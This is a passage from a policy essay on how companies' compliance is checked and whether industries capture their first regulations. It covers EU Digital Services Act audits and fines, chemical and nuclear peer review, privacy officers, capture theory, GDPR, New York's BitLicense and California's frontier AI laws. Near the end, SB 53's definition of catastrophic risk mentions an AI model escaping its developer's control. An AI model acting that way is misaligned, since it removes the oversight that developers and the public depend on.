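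Each company on the list must assess its "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors, health and fundamental rights. It must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launch, and must reduce the risks it finds. It needs a compliance function that is independent of the departments running the service. The head of that function reports directly to the company's management body, which must approve any decision to dismiss them. This is weaker protection than Facebook's officers have in the United States, because the chief executive may sit on the management body.

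Every year the company pays an independent auditor to check all this. The auditor cannot have recently sold the company consulting services on the same matters. It gives a separate opinion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the company must correct any deficiencies the audit finds and publish what it has done in an audit implementation report. The risk assessments and audits also become public, so outsiders no longer need a freedom of information request to read them.

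### What the audits found

The first audits came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. According to Gjorgjiev (2026), every report except Wikipedia's included at least one negative conclusion. A year later, 19 of the 21 services whose reports had appeared still had one. But KPMG (2026), which audits some of these platforms, calculated that 72 per cent of opinions were positive in the first year and 79 per cent in the second, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. In the second year, platforms most often failed in their duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and to tell them how to appeal. Auditors marked down 43 per cent of platforms for this.

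That duty is easy to check, because an auditor can read a sample of notices. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are the core of the act and much harder to audit. Albert (2025) read all 19 first-year reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors mostly checked paperwork, such as whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a measure. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to assess a new feature, but did not judge whether the platform should already have assessed a particular one. Deloitte, another of the auditors, reports in *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that a rule on the compliance function was among the duties with the best results. That rule requires the management body to approve the company's risk policies at least once a year, which an auditor can confirm from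 the minutes.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the first 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors checked the data platforms publish about themselves.

Three accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, and many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Their industry group advised members to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating the duty being audited, saying that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Auditors withheld opinions on this basis for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, so readers did not learn what the auditors thought of the risk assessments that most worried the regulator.

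FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the only firm in the first year to give negative opinions on risk duties, even though the Commission was investigating X at the time. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and moderation affected the risks. X also claimed to have assessed its data risks separately, but could not produce the document. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation. For the second year it hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

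FTI has continued to be blunt with other clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year running. Pornhub kept its auditor but still refuses to check ages across its site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites. The audit put this disagreement on record but couldn't make the company change.

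### Fines and findings to late 2026

The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, two years after it opened the investigation. It fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, including by selling a "blue checkmark" that deceived users (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's corrective plan.

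The next fines were for bad risk assessments. In May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the assessment, its first, did not reflect its current systems.

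In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the act so far, for not doing enough about unsafe and counterfeit goods. AliExpress replied that it had invested heavily in risk assessment (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Both may be true, since a company can spend a lot on assessing risk and still let such goods through.

Several other cases are at the preliminary stage, where the company can still reply:

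- On 6 November the Commission challenged TikTok's "For You" feed, which it says can draw users into repeated videos about sadness or body image. TikTok had named some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had not properly analysed them, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".
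- Later that month Temu faced a second case. The Commission says that Temu penalises single shops and not the traders who run several of them, and often leaves product test reports unchecked, as Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, reports.
- On 3 December the Commission found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

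All four services on which auditors withheld an opinion in 2024 have since received a fine or a preliminary finding about their risk management. This suggests there were faults to find, though it doesn't show that the auditors would have found the same ones, since they withheld opinions precisely where the Commission already had suspicions.

### Checking by peers

Companies in the same industry can also check each other. They know the work, and one firm's disaster can damage them all. Two American industries tried this in the 1980s with very different results.

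A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. A few years later, the American chemical makers' trade association required its members to adopt codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, under a scheme called Responsible Care. For years members reported their own progress without outside verification, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

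In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that had not joined, using the emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. They found no evidence that the scheme had sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join to improve their reputation without changing anything.

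Later studies had mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in a 2013 study of plants from 1988 to 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. But their companion study of accidents found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. A possible explanation is that an explosion badly damages the company itself, so managers welcomed help in preventing one, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. These results describe a weaker form of the scheme, before the association required certification by outside auditors.

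Nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes how it works in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Teams that include engineers from other companies spend many days inside a plant, watch people work and grade the plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but the industry's chief executives hear them in front of one another at an annual meeting. Insurers also take the grades into account, so a bad grade costs the plant's owner money.

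Even so, the institute needed the government's help with one stubborn member, the company that ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but the company's executives had stalled. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives left the following year.

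Nuclear operators had unusual reasons to be strict with each other. They were few, they hardly competed for customers, and another accident could have closed all their plants. Chemical companies were more numerous, and the public was less likely to blame all of them for one firm's emissions. Social media companies compete hard for the same users and advertisers, and a scandal at one can benefit another, so they would probably struggle to copy the nuclear institute.

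### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Advantage | Reason to go easy |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | They can see everything, including plans | Their managers decide their pay and promotion |
| Peers | They know the work and what good practice looks like | They may want the same leniency next year |
| A hired assessor | It has skilled people and some distance from the firm | The client pays, sets the scope and can change assessor |
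| The regulator | It can punish, and the firm cannot replace it | It has few staff and may fear a lawsuit or a political fight |

An unwilling firm can ignore its own staff and its assessor but not the regulator, though the regulator is slow. AliExpress paid in 2026 for conduct up to the middle of 2025. Internal staff could have acted the same day if they had the authority. For a young firm with little money, the most useful arrangement is probably internal staff who can delay a launch, plus an assessor who is hired by someone other than the chief executive and can be removed by the regulator. Facebook's 2019 order comes close to this. Frontier AI companies, which have begun to work with external auditors, will also have to decide who chooses the auditor and who sees the result.

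Assessors can also achieve more when they have a standard to apply. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and by 2026 most platforms measured their child protection against them, according to Scott and Jahangir. Auditors can check a platform against such guidelines, but when they had only the words "systemic risk" to apply, most resorted to checking documents.

### What privacy officers do all day

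Two bodies of fieldwork inside companies produced conflicting findings. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. They published the first results in 2011 and extended the work to four European countries for their 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*. Many of the American officers were influential. They had access to senior management and the board, took part in strategic decisions, and placed privacy staff in the business units, where the staff could raise problems while a product could still be changed.

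The officers attributed much of this influence to the vagueness of American law. The FTC could punish any practice it considered unfair or deceptive, so following a list of rules wasn't enough, and a company needed someone senior to judge what customers and the agency would accept. Laws that forced companies to announce data breaches also helped, because a privacy officer could show the board what a breach had cost a competitor. Bamberger and Mulligan found similar influence in Germany. In Spain and France, privacy staff spent more of their effort on paperwork for the regulator and had less say in the business.

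Ari Waldman, a law professor, thought this picture came from the top of the organisation, so he went to talk to the people who build the products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) he interviewed engineers, product managers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies. Many engineers understood privacy narrowly, as encryption or as giving users a notice, and they often designed products without anyone from the privacy team present. *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on several more years of interviews and observation, describes privacy staff who sincerely believed in their work but whose employers had reduced it to filling in forms. A privacy impact assessment is meant to make a company consider whether to collect certain data at all, but it became a checklist that a junior employee could complete after the main decisions. Waldman calls this symbolic compliance, and he draws on a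 theory from sociology that the procedures companies invent can end up defining what the law requires.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview privacy leaders, who work at better companies than average and have reason to think their job matters. Waldman relied on people willing to talk about their employers, and some of them probably had a grievance. A privacy officer could also persuade the board and still be unknown to an engineer four levels down. Neither study shows how common either kind of company is.

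Bamberger and Mulligan found that open-ended duties gave privacy officers power, while Waldman argues that such duties let companies decide what compliance means. The Digital Services Act offers some evidence for both views. Before anyone enforced the Act's vague duty to assess systemic risk, platforms and auditors reduced it to producing documents. After the Commission fined Temu €200 million for a generic assessment, compliance officers at other marketplaces could cite the fine when asking for better data. So a vague duty probably helps compliance staff only if the company expects enforcement.

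### Signs an outsider can look for

The best sign of real compliance is that compliance staff have delayed, changed or stopped a product. An outsider can ask for an example and for the name of the person who made the decision. If a company's privacy reviews have approved every launch, either its engineers are very careful or the reviews have little effect. Firms may keep such cases private, but they should be able to describe one to a regulator or a journalist without revealing secrets.

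A risk assessment is easier to judge now that European law makes platforms publish theirs. A genuine one contains facts that only that company could supply, such as how often its recommendation system shows users an illegal product. Temu's could have described almost any online shop. Assessments should also change from year to year as the company learns. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, notes that the Commission called Meta's assessment of under-13s on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary" because Meta gave too little weight to outside evidence of how many children use them.

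Large numbers can mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform or a small part of it. The first round of European audits came to almost 3,000 pages, but the length doesn't help readers either.

A favourable audit, such as Facebook's, is weak evidence of compliance. A company's response to an unfavourable one is more revealing. A firm that takes compliance seriously will publish the criticism, fix some of the problems and argue openly about the rest. X rejected the criticism and changed auditor, and outsiders could see both in public documents. Companies can change auditor for innocent reasons, and some European audit rules require it periodically, so a useful check is whether the new auditor examined the points the old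 one criticised.

Someone inside the firm usually knows about a failure first, so it also helps to check how many days later the assessor, the regulator and the affected users learned of the most recent one. At Facebook, users did not find out for more than two years.

Finally, outsiders can check who has the power to dismiss the head of compliance, and whether a randomly chosen engineer can name the person who reviews new products. Both show more than job titles do. If several senior compliance staff leave within a few days, as they did at Twitter, outsiders should assume that the programme has stopped working until the company shows otherwise.

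## Judging whether companies shaped the first rules, and who gained

PwC judged Facebook's privacy programme against a description written by Facebook's own managers. Facebook did not have to lobby for this arrangement, which let it decide much of what its order meant in practice. Even companies without policy staff, money or access to officials can influence rules by example, when a regulator or court accepts what they already do as compliance. Asking for rules directly, as Monsanto's executives did when they visited the vice president, usually takes at least one of those resources.

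### Influence by asking

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Governments can compel people and companies cannot, so companies try to get governments to use that power for them. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought most industries would rather have limits on entry than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

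Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, but refiners had far more reason to study the quotas than any single driver did.

Stigler's statistical evidence came from the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were lower in states where railways carried freight only short distances, and so faced the most competition from trucks. They were higher in states with many trucks on farms. This looks like the result of railway and farm lobbying, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a simpler explanation. Thinly populated states may have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. They add that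 Stigler's theory did not predict the deregulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications that soon followed, or the environmental rules that passed despite industry opposition.

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) had earlier described a slower process. In his life cycle of regulatory commissions, public anger leads to a new agency, which starts out energetic. The public then loses interest, and the agency regularly deals with the industry and hardly anyone else. Eventually its officials see their job as keeping the industry healthy.

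In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

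Stigler's account fits AT&T and Monsanto much better than it fits a cryptocurrency exchange with thirty employees. Small firms can organise, as the drone makers' associations did in state capitals, but they usually do so only after the first rules give them something to oppose.

### Influence by example

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained how companies influence law without lobbying. Her main case was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but said little about how employers could show they were complying. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and copied them from each other until almost every large employer had them. Lawyers then cited them in court, and judges started to treat them as signs of a fair employer, although the statutes did not require them.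 Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law gets part of its content from the organisations it governs.

Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested the theory on 1,024 employment discrimination opinions that federal judges wrote between 1965 and 1999, about one in fifty of those in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 types of policy, office and procedure. The researchers counted a judge as deferring only if the judge used one of these as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong signs that it did not.

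In one New York case, a company's procedure required an employee to report harassment to the supervisor she was accusing of it. The judge acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the company, because "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common. It appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 per cent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

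A follow-up study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), looked at who won. Employees won at least something in 43 per cent of the opinions. Each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds of an employee winning anything, after controlling for the type of case, the court and the judge's politics. The drop was about 70 per cent when a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate, so a policy the judge had not examined helped an employer nearly as much as one the judge had examined and approved.

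Judges may instead have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards to justify it. Krieger and colleagues concede they cannot rule this out. But they found the same association in 450 rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. They argue that the association matters either way, because other employers read the opinions and learn that a weak policy will protect them.

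Some of these measures work. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that setting hiring and promotion goals with deadlines, and holding employers accountable for them, increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the subject, lists, as a question for future research, the conditions under which symbolic measures might become effective.

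An example can probably spread faster in a young industry than it did in employment law, because there are few firms to copy and one agency to convince. A firm whose practice already meets the new rule also avoids a rush to comply, as the cable companies avoided one with emergency calling.

### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. Any regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Their own definition requires the industry to have pushed for the result on purpose. To claim that an industry has captured a rule, a critic should:

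- set out a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by statutes, so that capture means moving policy away from what the legislature intended. He and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Capture can also be corrosive, when companies get an agency to weaken rules they dislike or stop enforcing them.

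The standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the best-supported American case, but even there they find proof of the industry's own action hard to find. The case against each of the four young industries is incomplete, but the standard makes it easier to see which part is missing.

**Biotechnology.** For the NIH guidelines, the public interest is fairly easy to state: research should go ahead with precautions that match its risks. By 1982 the rules had moved a long way in the industry's favour, but the evidence on the safety of K-12 had changed too. Scientists, most of them at universities, had written the rules and then loosened them. Lilly asked for permission to use bigger vessels and supplied data. Companies did not capture the guidelines. This verdict is weak in that it counts only companies as the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss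 accept that other groups can capture a rule, and the researchers who judged the risk often wanted to do the experiments. A critic would still have to show that the precautions were loosened faster than the evidence justified.

The FDA's 1992 policy on genetically modified food is a better candidate for corrosive capture, though capture is unproven. Monsanto and its industry wanted light rules and got them over the written objections of agency scientists, but there is no proof that the public lost. Companies sent in their safety data anyway, and a 2016 National Academies of Sciences review found no substantiated evidence that the crops were riskier to health than conventional ones.

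**Telephony.** AT&T comes closest to meeting the test. President Wilson accepted the Kingsbury Commitment as a way to restore competition, yet AT&T ended up with nearly all of the long-distance market. Its president, Theodore Vail, had campaigned for regulation by commission, and its vice president signed the terms. This was probably weak capture, because customers of independent exchanges gained access to long-distance lines. Competition may also be the wrong standard. Many people at the time thought that one network served the public better than several whose customers could not call each other, and on that view policy hardly moved away from the public interest. Vail's advertisements show only that he wanted regulation, and he may not have foreseen what the Kingsbury terms would do.

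The FCC's treatment of Vonage doesn't seem to meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, which covers only policy that favours the industry "consistently or repeatedly". In 2003, Vonage asked the FCC to use federal power to cancel state rules, which Carpenter and Moss describe as a favourite way to deregulate in the George W. Bush years. The FCC granted the request, but six months later it ordered Vonage to provide emergency calling at great expense.

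The federal cryptocurrency rules are the clearest case of no capture. FinCEN applied an old statute to exchanges, which left no sign of having asked for it, and the result cost them money. New York made concessions after it published a draft licence in 2014, such as not requiring its approval for every new round of investment, but it kept the expensive duties. The verdict of no capture could still be wrong if banks and payment companies shaped the rules. They already had compliance departments and stood to gain if bitcoin firms had to pay for them too, but a motive alone does not meet the test. FTX plainly intended to influence the law and spent heavily on doing so, but it also falls short of the test because the bill it backed never passed.

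**Social media.** Facebook did not capture its 2012 order when the FTC wrote it. The company was the target of the case, and the FTC had already put very similar terms in a 2011 order against Google. The order weakened later, as the assessor accepted Facebook's account of its own controls and the FTC accepted the assessor's reports. That could count as capture, because the definition covers how an agency applies a rule as well as how it writes one. But there is no public evidence that Facebook set out to weaken the order, and the FTC's shortage of privacy staff explains the result about as well. Edelman's theory fits this case better than Stigler's. The conclusion about intent is tentative, because companies negotiate consent orders in private and outsiders cannot read the files.

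Firms without policy staff seem to have had very little influence on the first rules by asking. They affected the rules mostly by supplying information or by having a working practice that the regulator could adopt, and even then the company that provided the information or practice was usually an established one such as Lilly.

### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Companies can gain from a rule they never wanted. Suppose a rule costs every firm $2 million a year for a compliance officer, a few analysts, software and an outside assessor. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 million a year and 0.2 per cent for one with $1 billion. If both had a 15 per cent profit margin before the rule, the small firm goes from a profit of $1.5 million to a loss of $500,000, while the large firm's profit falls from $150 million to $148 million.

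Real rules burden small firms less than this, because some of the cost grows with the business. Coinbase, for example, needed more analysts as it gained customers. If the same rule also costs each firm 2 per cent of its revenue, the small firm pays 22 per cent in total and the large one 2.2 per cent. The gap is then tenfold instead of hundredfold, which is still large enough to decide which firms survive.

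The economist Sam Peltzman thinks that even rules that do good on balance can favor large firms over small ones. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he cites the FDA's requirement that companies prove their drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that critics made the same complaint about a California AI bill in 2024.

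Lawmakers can also tilt a rule toward small firms, because those firms have votes and sympathetic legislators. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 per cent, a pattern that Stigler thought typical of industries with many firms. The Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties only on the largest platforms. A consent order is the extreme case, since only the company that signed it has to pay to comply.

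### Who gained from Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018, is the best-studied recent example of a rule that covers firms of nearly every size. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the law took effect, the websites reduced their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15 per cent. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the researchers' measure of concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

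The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. In a separate study of more than 110,000 websites, Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) similarly found that every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less than the others and increased its share of advertising and analytics. Website owners probably feel safer with a supplier they have heard of when they can be fined for mishandling visitors' data.

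Both studies count how many websites used each supplier, so they do not show how much money moved. Nor do they show whether the suppliers that lost out had been treating personal data well, and the law was meant to stop some of their practices. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied a different market, Google's app store, and estimated that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Their results suggest that the law also hurt developers who had not yet entered the market.

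American technology companies lobbied to soften the GDPR while the EU was drafting it. Google's larger share was therefore a side effect of a law its industry had resisted, not a sign that the industry had captured it.

### Who left New York

The BitLicense took effect in June 2015, and firms already serving New York had until August to apply. Twenty-two firms applied in the first round, while the *New York Business Journal* counted at least ten that left the state instead. Those that left included the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex, and ShapeShift, which let people swap cryptocurrencies without opening an account.

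The application fee was only $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put its total cost of applying, including lawyers and staff time, at about $100,000. Staying compliant would add to that. Kraken left New York, telling its customers that complying would cost more than the market there was worth to it. ShapeShift left for a reason other than cost: it objected on principle to collecting customers' personal details. A regulator worried about money laundering may even have wanted a service that wouldn't identify its customers to leave. Not every firm left completely. In 2021 Bitfinex settled with New York's attorney general, who had found that it was still dealing with New Yorkers.

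The timing of the rules also favoured existing firms. Those that had applied by the deadline could keep trading while the state considered their applications, and Coinbase did not receive its licence until January 2017. A company that started after August 2015 needed a licence before it could serve customers in the state. Carrigan and Coglianese note that any clause exempting existing firms from a new requirement raises the relative cost of entering the market. In 2020 New York tried to lower that cost with a conditional licence, which lets a newcomer start by working with a firm that already has approval. PayPal was the first company to get one.

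### When help improves the rule

Companies that give a regulator information are also trying to influence it, and this sometimes improves the rule. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models this formally. An industry can spend money on lobbying that only shifts the regulator's preferences, or on work that shifts them and also produces information that makes the policy less uncertain. The industry would have less reason to produce that information if the regulator were immune to influence, so the model implies that making an agency completely resistant to capture is not generally the best choice. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often the information is worth the influence.

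Carrigan and Coglianese say Stigler assumed that an industry's interest and the public's must conflict, and so neglected the possibility that both could gain. Biotechnology offers some support for that possibility. Lilly's engineering data gave NIH a reason to lift the 10-litre limit, and the public got insulin sooner while Lilly profited.

A company's help is easiest to trust when others can check it. NIH officials and committee members visited Lilly's plant, and the advisory committee held most of its discussions in public. A company that provides a summary but withholds the underlying tests may be just as honest, but the regulator can't tell. The regulator should also ask other firms the same question, since a rival with a different process has an incentive to point out errors.

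### How long the first rules lasted

| First rule | First major change | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight of telephone companies, 1910 | Congress moved it to the new FCC in 1934 | Later statute in force |
| Kingsbury Commitment, 1913 | In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with the ICC's approval | Obsolete |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | NIH rewrote them in 1978 | Still mandatory at institutions with NIH funding for the work |
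| Facebook's FTC order, 2012 | A stricter version took effect in 2020 | Stricter version in force |
| FinCEN's guidance, 2013 | FinCEN issued much longer guidance in 2019 | Exchanges are still money transmitters |
| New York's cryptocurrency licence, 2015 | The state added a conditional licence in 2020 | In force |

Apart from the 1910 statute, all of these rules changed substantially within about eight years, but the basic decisions behind them lasted much longer. Gene-splicing laboratories still answer to a local committee, and exchanges still belong to the legal category that FinCEN gave them in a single day.

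A rule's long life does not prove that the industry likes it. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and he concluded that the cost now protected them from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms could have stopped asking because of inertia, public support for the limits or the difficulty of passing any law through Congress. Licensed exchanges in New York have now paid to comply too, and if they did not ask for changes, the reason would be equally hard to determine.

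The changes also only partly fit Bernstein's life cycle. The Kingsbury limits and the NIH guidelines loosened with age, as he would have expected, though new evidence explains much of the loosening at NIH. But Facebook's order got stricter, and the FCC was more than thirty years old when it let MCI compete with AT&T, the company it had regulated longest. Weingast's (1978) model allows movement in both directions. In it, politicians reward an agency for serving whichever groups vote on the issue, so producers dominate when the public stops paying attention, but a captured agency can recover when the public starts again. This fits Facebook, whose order tightened after newspapers reported the Cambridge Analytica story. It doesn't explain MCI, because few voters in the 1960s cared who provided private telephone lines between St Louis and Chicago.

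Public attention often comes from an accident. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 and replaced it with a tougher one in 1852, so any owners who found the first law undemanding had fourteen years under it. Congress replaced the law again in 1871. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* classes the steamboat laws among the efforts that failed to prevent the harm they targeted.

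## The first rules for frontier AI and the companies' part in them

Frontier AI companies came under their first American safety statute on 1 January 2026. For two and a half years before that, most of the rules they followed were their own promises. When legislators acted, the largest companies had lawyers, policy staff and published safety documents, which most bitcoin exchanges lacked in 2013. Those documents show what the companies were already doing, so it is easier than in the older industries to see how much of the law came from those practices.

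### From promises to a vetoed bill

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, let outsiders look for flaws and protect "unreleased model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. That October President Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

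Meanwhile, the companies were turning their promises into frontier AI frameworks, published accounts of how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. No regulator could punish a company that broke these promises.

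California tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

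Newsom also asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Their team published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems and use their own expertise to manage the risks. The state would add independent checks, such as outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. One reviewer of the draft was Deirdre Mulligan, who had found with Kenneth Bamberger that open-ended duties could strengthen privacy officers.

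### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The California Legislature (2025) analysis lists three sponsors for SB 53, all of them advocacy groups rather than companies: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

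The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. If 25,000 chips each did a thousand trillion operations a second, they would take about six and a half weeks to reach that number. DLA Piper (2025) points out that Biden's order used the same threshold and that the European Union's is a tenth as high. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year.

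The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

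The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets these main duties:

| Duty | Who must do it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer | Publish by the time a new model is released, with its intended uses and any restrictions |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
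| Whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | No retaliation against covered employees who report a catastrophic danger |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Write it, publish it, comply with it and review it every year |
| Changes to the framework | Large developers | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months |

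Companies send the incident reports and summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them out of public records. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

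A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in this group and 0.005 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 billion, so the deterrent is mostly the publicity and the possibility of many violations at once.

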